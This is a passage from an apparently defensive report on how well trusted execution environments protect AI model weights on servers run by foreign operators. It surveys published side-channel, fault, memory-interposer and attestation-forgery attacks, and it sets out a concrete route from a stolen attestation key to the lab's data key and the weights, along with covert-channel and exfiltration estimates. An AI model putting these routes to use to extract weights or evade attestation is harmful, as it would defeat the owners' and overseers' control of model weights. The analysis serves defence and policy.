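
The demonstration used about 20 queries per weight to recover all first-layer weights of a small network with 11 inputs, but it recovered only some weights from deeper layers. Earlier attacks that used only a model's answers needed about 100 queries per weight. Even if the demonstrated method worked on every layer, extracting a model with a trillion weights would take 20 trillion queries, or over 600 years at 1,000 queries per second. However, *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* reports that activation functions with this flaw appear throughout popular machine-learning frameworks, and recommends vetting those frameworks as strictly as cryptographic libraries.

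A model's architecture leaks more easily than its weights. In *DNN Latency Sequencing*, Park, Kong and colleagues (2026) single-stepped neural networks in SGX enclaves and timed each instruction. Different layers call different functions, and each function has a recognisable timing pattern. They recovered the architecture with 93.6 to 97.3 percent accuracy across three software libraries. The attacker has to control the operating system, know which version of the library the model uses, and be able to start inference runs, but does not need physical access. Knowing the architecture is the usual first step towards stealing the weights.

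#### HyperTheft

The attack most often cited as stealing weights from a TEE is *HyperTheft*, which exploits AMD's deterministic memory encryption. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) recorded which writes to an address left the ciphertext unchanged, a pattern that depends partly on the weights. They then trained a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network, to turn such patterns into a working model. The attacker needs to know only the type of input and the task, and never has to query the victim model.

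The resulting models performed the victim's task with 77 to 97 percent accuracy, but their weights differed from the victim's. Yuan and colleagues explain that exact recovery fails because a neural network writes intermediate results that mix many weights together, and these results reveal only some of the weights. In cryptographic software, each bit of the key directly determines what the program writes to memory, so the key leaks completely. Getting even a few weights wrong can make a network useless.

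HyperTheft would also be hard to apply to a large language model. To copy a classifier with k categories, it builds k models that each answer one yes-or-no question, and it has to observe at least k runs. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary that often exceeds 100,000 tokens. The attack also depends on the host seeing the memory in which the processor does the arithmetic, but with a confidential GPU, most of that arithmetic happens in GPU memory that the host can't read.

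AMD's microcode patch probably does less to mitigate the channel behind HyperTheft than Park and colleagues suggest, because it protects the registers a processor saves when it leaves a virtual machine, while HyperTheft monitors ordinary memory. AMD's newest server processors can hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor, which closes the channel to software attacks.

The same channel also exposes prompts. *CIPHERSTEAL* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used it to recover the data a user feeds into a protected network.

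### Changing what a program does

A hypervisor has to deliver interrupts to its virtual machines, for instance to announce that a network packet has arrived. Heckler (Schlüter, Sridhara et al., 2024) showed that it could also deliver false ones. Linux treated one interrupt as a request from the running program, and its response changed a register. If the register held the result of a password check at that moment, "failed" could become "passed". The attack bypassed the login program OpenSSH and obtained administrator rights through the program sudo. Both SEV-SNP and TDX were vulnerable.

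CacheWarp (Zhang, Gerlach and colleagues, 2024) broke a basic guarantee of AMD's SEV-SNP, that a program reads what it last wrote. A malicious hypervisor could make the processor discard recent writes that were still in its cache, so that the program later read an old value. Zhang and colleagues used this to log in without a password, gain administrator rights, and recover an RSA key by making a cryptographic library produce faulty signatures.

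Heracles (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) exploited the hypervisor's ability to move an SEV-SNP virtual machine's pages in memory. The processor re-encrypts a page at each new location, and the hypervisor could read the ciphertext. By choosing locations and comparing ciphertexts, the hypervisor could test guesses about a page's contents and recover passwords and keys.

A model owner can remove the most obvious targets by building an image without OpenSSH, sudo or any other way to log in, which leaves no password check to corrupt. But the inference software performs other checks, such as whether a signature is valid or whether a caller may read a file, and a fault at the right moment could reverse those results too. Targeting these checks would take an attacker more work, because nobody has published a method for that particular program.

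### Forged microcode and unprotected start-up

Microcode is a layer of instructions inside the processor that defines how it carries out its more complicated operations. Chip makers correct faults by publishing microcode updates, and the processor should accept only updates that the maker has signed.

Researchers at Google found that AMD's processors used an unsuitable hash function to check the signature on microcode. This allowed an attacker with administrator rights on the host to write their own microcode and make it pass as AMD's. The flaw, CVE-2024-56161, affected every generation of AMD's Zen processors from 2017 onwards.

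In a demonstration, Google made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. An operator who can predict a TEE's random numbers can work out the temporary private key the TEE uses during key release and use it to decrypt the data key. Google did not recover any weights, but an attacker who can rewrite the processor's instructions would have little need for a side channel to recover them.

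A later flaw affected the Reverse Map Table, SEV-SNP's record of the owner of each page. The table can't protect itself until AMD's security processor finishes setting it up. In RMPocalypse (2025), Schlüter and Shinde showed that a hypervisor could overwrite part of the table during setup. A single 8-byte write could defeat the protection of the virtual machines on the server, including their attestation.

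### What an independent analysis found in NVIDIA's confidential mode

Besides the exposed command queues and transfer timings described earlier, Gu and colleagues found weaknesses in two other paths between the confidential virtual machine and the H100, but neither exposed the weights.

When a program frees GPU memory, the driver commands a security processor on the GPU to wipe it. The driver signs these commands but doesn't encrypt them, and the signal that reports completion has no protection. A hostile host can see when wiping happens and could fake the completion signal. The driver might then reuse memory that still contains old data. The host still couldn't read that data, because the firewall blocks its access to the memory.

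Programs that share one address space between CPU and GPU memory use another path. The pointers to one of its command queues are unprotected, so a host might redirect the GPU to the host's own commands. Gu and colleagues think the signature check would probably stop the GPU from executing them. They recommend encrypting the remaining bookkeeping data and making all transfers take the same time, regardless of size.

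This is reassuring, but it covers only one H100 in one server. It does not cover the closed CUDA software that carries the weights or NVIDIA's later multi-GPU modes. Heckler or CacheWarp could also expose the weights through the virtual machine, even if NVIDIA's design had no flaws. An attacker inside that virtual machine could also use the many known attacks that require access to the same GPU.

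### Attacks between users of shared GPUs

Three papers from 2026 describe leaks between customers who share GPU hardware. The experiments all ran in ordinary mode, so they are evidence about cloud sharing and only indirectly about confidential computing.

*PAGE404* describes an attack on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU in one module. The hardware counts how often the GPU uses each region of the processor's memory, and a driver moves frequently used pages closer to the GPU. Customers in separate partitions of the GPU share these counters and the driver, so one customer's activity changes how soon another's pages move. Nazaraliyev and colleagues could tell which of 20 language models another customer was running with up to 94 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72 percent when they trained the attack on one provider's machine and tested it on another's. For one small model,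 they estimated the number of tokens processed with an average error of 4.6.

CENSUS tested a setup in which customers' containers shared one driver on the host. In confidential mode, the driver runs inside the virtual machine instead, and CENSUS could not partition an H100 in this mode. NVIDIA replied that the leak was coarse and that it did not consider the leak a security issue, so no patch is expected.

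Software attacks can also work between physically separate GPUs. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a program on one GPU time its own reads from the server's main memory. The reads slowed down when a model on another GPU wrote to many different memory pages. They inferred the length of the model's answers from the length of the slowdown. They could separate the requests in about two thirds of attempts, and in those attempts the correlation was 0.99. For some models, they could also tell whether the model had refused to answer.

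A production setup with the inference software vLLM did not leak. Confidential mode may well suppress the signal too, because it sends data through staging buffers, and Song and colleagues saw no signal when data passed through an intermediate buffer. They did not test whether it does. An operator gains little from the attack anyway, since it already sees the size and timing of the encrypted replies.

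The third leak is inside the GPU's load/store unit, which handles nearly every memory access. Han and Talbot (2026), in *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, recovered a complete 128-bit AES key from an H100 by timing 1 million to 25 million encryptions. The attack works on encryption programs that look up values in tables. It probably does not threaten the keys that protect weights on their way to the GPU, because the copy engines have dedicated AES hardware.

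Han and Talbot also built a hidden channel between two programs on the same H100. It carried 44 million bits per second with an error rate below 1 percent, fast enough to send a terabyte in about two days instead of 30 years. The sender again has to cooperate, and both programs have to run on the GPU at the same time, so a model owner can prevent this by never sharing a GPU. On a shared GPU, a hostile program could use such a channel to send data out even if its own network connection is closed.

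### Flaws in the code inside the TEE

A hostile or faulty program that the model owner has loaded into the TEE can expose the weights without breaking the TEE itself. Attestation identifies the software but doesn't check that it is safe. If the approved inference program has a bug that lets a user run code, an attacker's code can run where the weights are unencrypted, while the hardware continues to sign valid attestation quotes.

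Such bugs are common in inference software. In August 2025, NVIDIA fixed a chain of flaws in its Triton Inference Server that the security company Wiz had found. Together, the flaws let a remote attacker take over the server without logging in. In November 2025, the developers of vLLM fixed CVE-2025-62164. Some versions accepted prompts as raw numbers instead of text, and a malicious prompt could corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. The operator of a foreign data centre can exploit flaws like these by sending a request as an ordinary customer.

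A compromised dependency, a third-party library that someone has tampered with, is harder to notice. For five days in December 2022, Linux users who installed a test version of PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning framework, could also receive a malicious package called torchtriton. It collected login keys and personal files and sent them to an outside server. A lab that built its image in those days would have measured the package with the rest of the image and approved the result. A reproducible build would not have helped, because every party would have downloaded the same package.

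The model owner can limit the damage by dividing the image into two programs. The large inference program, which reads untrusted prompts, gets no network access. A small, separately audited program passes prompts in and answers out, and limits how much data can leave. This is close to RAND's condition that the code have no way to output the weights or the key. That condition is difficult to enforce fully, because a compromised inference program can hide data in its answers. At 1,000 answers a second with 100 hidden bits in each, leaking a terabyte would take about two and a half years. The data key would fit into three answers, so the image should erase it as soon as the weights are decrypted.

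### Patching a server in another country

Defenders of TEEs can fairly call these ordinary bugs. Researchers usually report them privately, manufacturers fix most of them, and a key service can check a machine's firmware version before releasing any keys. None of the attacks above recovered the weights of a large language model.

The reply works best where the model owner can install the fix:

| Attack | Public since | Remedy | Who applies it |
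|---|---|---|---|
| CacheWarp | November 2023 | Microcode for third-generation AMD server chips; none for older ones | Operator |
| Heckler | April 2024 | Changes to Linux, beginning in December 2023 | Model owner |
| CounterSEVeillance | October 2024 | Protected counters on newer chips; constant-time code on older ones | Operator or model owner |
| TDXdown | October 2024 | New TDX module; constant-time code against instruction counting | Operator and model owner |
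| CVE-2024-56161 | February 2025 | New microcode and firmware | Operator |
| Heracles | August 2025 | Hidden ciphertext on newer chips, or a ban on moving pages | Operator and model owner |
| RMPocalypse | October 2025 | New firmware | Operator |

Several of these attacks can be fully prevented only with a newer processor. Software patches can't fully protect a server that is already in another country, so the lab can only refuse to use the older chips or accept the risk.

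Fixing one attack doesn't prevent others of the same type. After Intel repaired its single-stepping detector, Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues published new ways to single-step TDX in 2025. In 2026, Rauscher, Weissteiner and Gruss used performance counters to leak data from TDX, much as CounterSEVeillance had done on AMD's chips.

A bigger problem is the delay before a flaw is found and fixed. Google reported CVE-2024-56161 to AMD on 25 September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix on 17 December. During those twelve weeks, an affected server with the latest firmware would have passed every check while remaining open to attack. The flaw had existed for about seven years by then, and an intelligence agency that found it first would have had no reason to report it.

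Once a flaw is public, the key service can withhold keys from any machine that lacks the fix, but this does not protect weights already loaded in a TEE. A hostile operator can leave the old firmware in place, keep the virtual machine running, and wait for researchers to publish an attack that works against that firmware.

Software that erases the weights unless it regularly gets fresh permission is worth having, but the operator can suspend the virtual machine before the current permission expires. The erasing code then never runs, and the weights stay in memory for as long as the machine has power.

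The lab also cannot recover by changing the key, because the operator can still open the old encrypted file with a data key it has already extracted.

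## Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

An exported server sits in its operator's building, so the operator can open the case, and the operator also controls the hypervisor. Most of the attacks in this section require both kinds of access, which an outsider would struggle to get.

Nearly all of these attacks target the memory modules, which are removable circuit boards, or the wires that connect them to the processor. A processor TEE encrypts everything it stores in memory, but on current server chips the encryption is deterministic and the processor cannot check whether the data it reads back is the latest version.

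For years, physical attacks on server memory looked expensive. In 2020, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, showed how to record the addresses that an SGX processor sends to its memory. The addresses are unencrypted, so they revealed the program's access patterns but not its data. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, cites this attack as needing about $170,000 of equipment, and adds that companies building on TEEs often dismissed such attacks as possible only in a laboratory with expensive equipment.

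### BadRAM, Battering RAM and WireTap

Each memory module has a small chip that stores the module's size, which the computer reads at start-up. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) doubled the recorded size using about $10 of equipment and one-time access to the module. The computer then used extra addresses that were aliases for memory cells that already had an address. *BadRAM* used these aliases to break the attestation of AMD's SEV-SNP.

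According to *AMD VM security tools can be bypassed, letting hackers infilitrate your devices*, BadRAM works on both DDR4 and DDR5, the two latest generations of server memory. Some manufacturers leave the size chip unlocked, and an administrator may be able to change it in software on those modules. AMD's advisory rated the flaw medium, at 5.4 out of 10. Intel's server chips already searched for aliases at start-up, and AMD added a similar check.

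Battering RAM, which followed in September 2025, defeated the start-up check on DDR4 servers. Its interposer passes signals through normally while the computer starts, then creates the alias. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says the interposer costs less than 50 euros. Intel says the attack gives arbitrary read and write access to SGX memory, including SGX's attestation keys. The attack also works on SEV-SNP.

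Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap, another attack on DDR4, at about the same time. Their interposer records traffic without altering it. They built a dictionary of ciphertexts on a server with a third-generation Intel Xeon processor and recovered the key that SGX uses for attestation. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that they built the interposer from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000.

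### TEE.fail

In October 2025 the WireTap researchers extended their method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. They tested fifth-generation Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 server chips, again with equipment costing less than $1,000. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected too.

The equipment could observe only one memory channel, but Intel requires at least 16 on a server that uses TDX, so Chuang and colleagues modified the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. An intruder with access to the memory slots but no control of the software would have seen mostly irrelevant traffic.

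The attack on the Intel machine recovered the Provisioning Certification Key, which both SGX and TDX attestation depend on. The machine had every available update, and Intel's attestation service rated it "UpToDate".

On the AMD machine, the researchers recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's newest chips can hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, but the same ciphertext still travels over the wires to the memory modules.

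The drop in the attack's price from $170,000 to under $1,000 matters less for a host state than for other attackers. Even the higher price is about 0.2 percent of the estimated $78 million that OpenAI spent on training GPT-4, so a government seeking a comparable model could always have afforded the attack. At the lower price, a small data-centre company or a single dishonest technician can afford it too. Both figures exclude the researchers' time, which probably cost more, but later attackers can save much of that time by reading the published work.

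### How repeated ciphertexts reveal a signing key

The keys in these attacks belong to a signature method called ECDSA. To sign a message, the program picks a secret random number *k*, uses it once and discards it. Apart from the fact that the real arithmetic keeps only remainders, every signature satisfies this equation:

s × k = h + r × d

Here *h* is the hash of the message, *r* and *s* make up the published signature, and *d* is the private key. An outsider knows *h*, *r* and *s*, but one equation is not enough to find both *k* and *d*. If the outsider also learns *k*, the private key follows immediately. With h = 7, r = 4, s = 11 and k = 5:

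11 × 5 = 7 + 4 × d, so d = 12

Memory traffic reveals *k* because the program processes *k* in small pieces. If the pieces are 4 bits long, the program first prepares a table of 16 values, one for each possible piece. Then, for each piece of *k*, it copies the matching table value into working memory and calculates with it.

Constant-time code does not prevent this, because the copied value still has to depend on the piece. Under deterministic encryption, each of the 16 values has its own recognisable ciphertext at a given address. Chuang and colleagues matched the ciphertexts they saw during signing to the table entries and read off *k* piece by piece, which let them recover Intel's key from a single signature.

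### From one stolen key to the weights

Intel issues a certificate for each machine's Provisioning Certification Key. That key certifies another key, which signs the machine's attestation quotes. A remote verifier can't inspect the machine, so it relies on these signatures. With the stolen Provisioning Certification Key, Chuang and colleagues certified their own signing key and could then use any computer to sign any SGX or TDX quote they liked.

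An operator that steals the certification key from one of its own servers can obtain the data key that the AI lab releases only to an approved TEE. The operator contacts the lab's key service from an ordinary machine and makes a key pair. It writes the approved measurement, the lab's nonce and its own public key into a quote, then signs the quote with the stolen key. The signature, certificate chain and measurement are all valid, so the service encrypts the data key with the operator's public key. The operator can then decrypt the weights file it already has on disk.

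The interposer can monitor only one of 16 channels, but that is enough because it never has to record the weights. The lab may not detect the theft from its log. If the operator forges the quote when the lab expects the service to start, the log shows one normal request, and the operator can keep serving customers from the stolen copy.

NVIDIA's GPU attestation does not prevent this. Chuang and colleagues tested dstack, a toolkit for running applications in TDX, by presenting an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own. They then ran two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, outside any TEE while passing NVIDIA's confidential computing check. The GPU's report was genuine, but the software that should tie it to a particular machine was running on a machine with a forged quote. A model owner who relied on that check could send weights to a GPU in ordinary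 mode.

Nobody has published an account of a theft of a company's secret weights by this route. The closest demonstration is probably by Chuang and colleagues, who showed that a malicious operator could extract configuration secrets without detection from BuilderNet, a system that uses TDX to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain.

Better protection for Intel's attestation keys would not be enough. In an attack on Secret, a blockchain network that runs private contracts in SGX, Chuang and colleagues took a private key directly from the application's enclave, without attacking the attestation keys. That key gave them the master key that every machine in the network shares. An inference TEE has similar secrets in memory, including the temporary private key that decrypts the lab's reply.

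AMD's attestation key is harder to reach with an interposer than Intel's, because Intel's designs keep the key in main memory and SEV-SNP does not. However, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) reports using only software to run unauthorised code on the security processor of third-generation AMD server chips and extract the root secret behind the attestation keys. An attacker who has this secret can presumably derive the signing key for the newest firmware version, so the key service's check for old firmware no longer helps on that chip. A firmware update can't replace the secret, because AMD built it into the hardware.

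### DDRop

All DDR5 interposers were passive until September 2026, when *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented one that changes what the memory contains. It drops selected writes without the processor detecting it, so the old ciphertext stays in the memory module and decrypts normally when the processor next reads it. The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding development and assembly.

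DDRop works on SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, but its most serious results are on TDX. Intel's TDX module keeps the encrypted tables that determine which physical memory a virtual machine can reach, and it clears each new table before use. When the interposer drops the writes that clear a table, the table keeps old contents that the attacker prepared, and the attacker's virtual machine can then reach any address in the server's memory.

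Two of the demonstrations bear directly on weights:

- *Reading a victim's memory.* De Meulemeester and colleagues switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory unencrypted, and restored the original settings. Each attempt had a 50 percent chance of success. The victim's attestation status did not change. This worked only in TDX's default mode, without cryptographic integrity.
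- *Forging a measurement.* They started a virtual machine with software of their choice and overwrote its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate one. The processor then signed the false measurement. This also worked in cryptographic integrity mode.

The forged measurement would cause the lab's key service to release the data key to a virtual machine with a back door. A genuine chip would sign the quote with its own key, so the lab would have no stolen key to revoke.

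The DDRop device is also harder to notice than its predecessors. TEE.fail had to slow the memory down to suit its second-hand equipment, whereas DDRop runs at full speed. Someone can install the device within minutes and carry out the rest of the attack in software. The effects are more limited on AMD's chips, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

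### Memory packaged with a GPU

None of these experiments read weights directly from the memory packaged with a GPU. They all relied on removable memory modules or on wires across the circuit board. A GPU such as the H100 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is sealed in the same package as the processor. *BOLT* (2025), a design for secure accelerators, describes direct snooping on such memory as extremely difficult. In their talk on BadRAM, De Meulemeester and colleagues named only two principled defences, tightly integrated memory and stronger cryptography.

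HBM is therefore where weights are best protected from an operator with tools. Sources still disagree about whether NVIDIA's Blackwell generation also encrypts it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that it does, although no cloud provider then offered a Blackwell GPU in confidential mode for testing. *CloakLM* (2026) states that both Hopper and Blackwell keep the weights in HBM as plaintext, because encryption would slow every memory access too much.

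The power overhead of encrypting memory may be tolerable. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) roughly estimates that encrypting all HBM traffic on an H100 would take about 11 percent of the chip's power. That figure is for encryption on the chip's general arithmetic units, so dedicated circuits would probably need less.

It is unclear how much an intelligence service would have to spend to open a GPU package and read the memory without destroying it. An attacker has little reason to try while it is easier to get the same weights through the server's main processor.

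### What the chip makers promise

Intel and AMD do not dispute these results. They reply that physical attacks are outside what their TEEs are designed to stop.

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by pointing to its 2021 description of server SGX, which already excluded such attacks. It declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, and kept the same position after TEE.fail. AMD announced no mitigations in its replies to Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) and TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Both companies also placed DDRop outside their threat models.

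A lab's key service can reject machines with outdated firmware, but no firmware version fixes these attacks. A server with an interposer attached can therefore have up-to-date firmware and pass the check.

The chip makers have a reasonable defence, because they published the limits years before the attacks and designed server TEEs for data centres where the operator provides physical security. A TEE can still keep out a remote intruder or an administrator who never enters the building. Chuang and colleagues mainly criticise services that use TEEs to remove the need to trust the operator, a purpose the hardware was not designed for.

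A foreign operator running the weights has physical access to the machine. RAND's advice for SL4 and SL5 requires a TEE that includes protection against physical attack. Intel and AMD say their server processors do not provide this protection, so the processors would fall short of the requirement even if nobody had built an interposer. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's threat model for its GPUs excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the memory.

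### Integrity and freshness in memory

Better memory protection would address the cause, but the available versions each stop only some of the attacks:

| Protection | BadRAM | Battering RAM | WireTap and TEE.fail | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for aliases at start-up | Yes | No | No | No |
| Intel's cryptographic integrity mode | Yes | Largely | No | Partly |
| A counter for every write, as in early SGX | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

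Intel recommends its cryptographic integrity mode against attacks that use aliases, and offers it on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. The mode detects altered data, so it does not stop an interposer that reads data without changing it. A model owner should still require the mode because it blocks the DDRop attack that reads another virtual machine's memory.

Only the counters of early SGX would stop everything in the table, because they produce a new ciphertext on every write and let the processor detect when an old value has been put back. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption on existing processors. Exported servers will therefore keep this weakness for as long as they run.

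Researchers have proposed ways to restore freshness with less overhead. In *SecDDR* (2022), the processor and the memory module set up a shared secret key and matching counters at start-up, then use them to authenticate their traffic. If an interposer dropped a write, the counters should no longer match. The design needs new logic in the memory modules and a certificate for each module, so the model owner would also have to trust the memory maker. It also might not hide repeated ciphertexts from a passive listener.

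No chip maker has announced a server processor that fixes this weakness. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix, partly because Intel dropped the counters for performance reasons.

### Enclosures and guards

A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened the machine. It can deter a technician who fears an inspection. It is much weaker against the operator, who controls when inspectors may enter.

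An enclosure could instead destroy secrets when someone opens it, as the better hardware security modules do. Erasing the server's memory would not be enough, because the operator could fit an interposer while the machine is off and no weights are present, then start it and request the key as usual. The enclosure would have to disable the processor's permanent attestation secret, so even a false alarm would make the processor useless for confidential computing. Technicians also need to open servers to replace failed parts.

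Guarding the building works well as long as the guards are not on the attacker's side. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways someone could fit a DDRop device: through a dishonest insider, by tampering during delivery, or through access compelled by a government. An operator can reduce the risk from insiders by never leaving one person alone with a server, even briefly, since installation takes only minutes. Inspecting the memory modules on arrival helps against tampering during delivery. Neither measure stops the host state, because it can order the guards to give it access.

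### Registers of chips and sites

Attestation identifies the chip and the software but not the machine's location. After TEE.fail, several services began to check where a machine is, or to accept only processors listed as being in secure locations.

Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, uses the unique identifier that each processor includes in its attestation quote. An organisation signs a certificate for every chip it manages. The lab checks the quote as usual and confirms that the organisation has certified the chip. The extra check adds about 5 milliseconds. It works even against stolen attestation keys, because the chip maker's certificate ties each key to the identifier of the chip it came from. Someone who buys a used server, extracts its key and forges quotes therefore can't claim to be in a trusted company's data centre.

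Sakurai compares it with several other schemes, including the four listed below it here:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Drawback, according to Sakurai |
|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation, for its own machines | Depends on that organisation's physical security |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel processors only |
| AMD's VLEK keys | AMD, for registered cloud companies | AMD processors only; apparently closed to other organisations |
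| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through a trusted platform module | Adds 300 to 550 milliseconds and the module's own flaws |
| Proof of Cloud | Several independent organisations | Costly checks and a majority vote for each addition |

Proof of Cloud's checks can include a visit by a witness and tamper-evident radio tags. Sakurai treats these checks as a burden, but they are the scheme's main benefit to a model owner who distrusts a foreign operator, because someone other than the operator has seen the machine. However, a visit establishes only where the machine was on that day.

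A register also helps with a weakness in how some services connect to TEEs. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports on research into encrypted connections that rely on attestation, including those of WhatsApp's AI service. An attacker could divert a connection from the intended server to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. Sakurai argues that the diversion does little harm if the register limits it to machines that no attacker can touch.

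That argument depends on who manages the machines, and Sakurai explicitly leaves out attackers with physical access to the organisation's own servers. A register is valuable if a cloud company that the lab trusts runs the foreign data centre, because it excludes every chip outside that company's buildings. If the lab distrusts the operator, the register shows only that the chip is in the attacker's building. The operator's forged quotes carry the identifier of an approved chip, so they pass this check too.

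### Revocation and limits on keys

When a lab learns that someone has extracted a chip's attestation key, the lab's key service can refuse that chip. Sakurai notes that a chip maker may take time to revoke a key, and that the organisation managing the machine can withdraw its own certificate sooner. A lab that keeps its own list of approved chips does not need to wait for either.

Revocation depends on someone noticing that a key was stolen, which is unlikely here. WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic, and DDRop restores what it changed in a victim's virtual machine. An operator that stole a key would be unlikely to report it, and may already have decrypted the weights by the time anyone else finds out.

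Users can limit where keys go before a theft occurs. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users approve individual processors in places known to be physically secure and send no secrets to any others. A lab that followed this advice strictly would not send its most valuable weights to an operator it distrusts, even if the operator used a TEE.

For sites in between, the lab can at least avoid Secret's mistake of letting one key decrypt everything by encrypting each model under a separate data key and giving each site only the keys it needs. A successful attack on a site then exposes only the models that run there. The lab can reduce the loss further by sending an older or less capable model.

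## Trust in the chip maker and its government

Every check that a lab's key service makes on a remote machine depends on a certificate from the chip maker. A mistake, a break-in or a government order could lead the maker to certify a false key, and the service would then release the weights to an impostor. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are US companies, so a US lab is under the same government as its suppliers, but a country that imports the servers relies on suppliers under a foreign government.

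### Where the keys come from

Gu and colleagues report that only one security processor on the H100 can use the identity key that NVIDIA fuses into each chip. NVIDIA's certificate authority signs a certificate to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine GPU. Intel also certifies its processors' keys.

According to Sakurai, the maker of a processor TEE knows either the chip's attestation key or the secret from which the chip derives it. For cloud companies registered with AMD, the chip can sign with a key derived from a seed that AMD's key service manages. Outsiders don't know whether NVIDIA keeps copies of the H100's keys.

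A maker could forge an attestation without a copy of a chip's private key. It could generate a new key pair on any computer, certify it as belonging to a genuine chip, and use it to sign a quote containing the approved measurement and the lab's nonce. The signatures would pass the lab's checks. Gloria Z points out that anyone able to certify a key can in principle do this for any measurement, without having a chip.

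NVIDIA also signs the GPU's firmware and the reference values for checking it, so anyone who controls the signing keys could install altered firmware on a genuine GPU and have it pass the check.

### Stolen keys, false certificates and state cooperation

| Failure | What the attacker can imitate | Does blocking one chip help? | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a chip's key | That chip | Yes, once the lab knows | The lab or the maker |
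| Someone compromises the certificate authority | Any chip, even one that doesn't exist | No | The maker |
| The maker cooperates with a state | Any chip, possibly with altered firmware or hardware too | No | Nobody, while the lab relies on that maker |

Attackers can get a chip's key with an interposer, and sometimes with software alone. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites the ÆPIC Leak, in which a processor failed to clear old data from an internal register. Software could read this data, extract secrets from running programs and forge attestations.

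A list of approved chips limits the damage from one stolen key, but it does little against a compromised certificate authority, because the attacker can write an approved chip's identifier into a false certificate. Sakurai's TEE Anchor, in which the site's owner signs a second certificate for each chip, has the same weakness. It compares only the chip's identifier and ignores the attestation key, because the key changes with every security update.

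A lab could instead record each chip's public key before the server leaves and accept only those keys. This would stop a thief who holds only the certificate authority's signing key, but not a maker that knows the chip's own secret. For processors, the lab would have to update its records after every firmware update that changes the key. The H100's identity key never changes, so the lab would have to record it only once.

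Makers can revoke certificates, and Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4* defines the revocation lists. But a maker cooperating with a spy agency would have no reason to revoke the false ones. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that nothing in the attestation protocol prevents such collusion. It adds that the agency could add a fake TEE to the network but could not necessarily decrypt the contents of a running TEE.

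That limit protects conversations already under way, but it does little to protect a model owner, because a fake TEE can obtain the data key just as a thief with a stolen chip key can. The agency would then need only the encrypted weights, which a foreign operator already has.

### What the lab and the importing country fear

A foreign host state controls the building but normally not the chip maker, so a US lab's main worry is physical access. Trusting a US chip maker adds relatively little risk, because the US government has more direct ways to pressure a US lab. A European developer has more to worry about, because it depends on the same chip makers but answers to a different government.

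Even a US lab has to trust companies other than the chip maker. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) lists manufacturing, assembly and deployment as stages where someone could tamper with the hardware. On some NVIDIA boards, a controller made by another company, Microchip, checks the GPU's first firmware. According to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee in December 2026 that computer makers combine NVIDIA's chips with other companies' parts before selling the machines. He was explaining how smuggling happens, but tampering could happen at the same stages.

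The importing country gets a machine that runs only firmware signed by a foreign company. If a foreign lab also runs a TEE on the machine, local officials can't inspect the software inside it. They can measure and restrict the machine's network traffic, but they can't read that traffic. The protection that stops the host state from accessing the weights also stops its officials from checking whether the machine is being used to spy.

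Attestation also gives the maker a limited way to interrupt a service. If NVIDIA revoked the certificates of every GPU in a country, labs that follow the normal procedure would stop releasing keys to those GPUs. The GPUs would still work, and models already running would keep running, but a ministry that relied on a protected foreign model would lose it at the next restart. Revocation would be much weaker than a remote command that disables the chip, a feature Chinese regulators asked NVIDIA about in 2025.

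### The H20 dispute

The H20 is a less capable chip that NVIDIA designed for China to comply with US export rules. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip, as Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*. The regulator cited US lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips. It also said that US experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

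Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the statement, which doesn't describe any test of an H20 or any specific flaw. A summons isn't a penalty under Chinese law, and the possible fines were at most 500,000 yuan for a company. A formal cybersecurity review, which officials had not opened into NVIDIA at that point, would have been far more serious. After the US memory maker Micron failed one in 2023, some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products.

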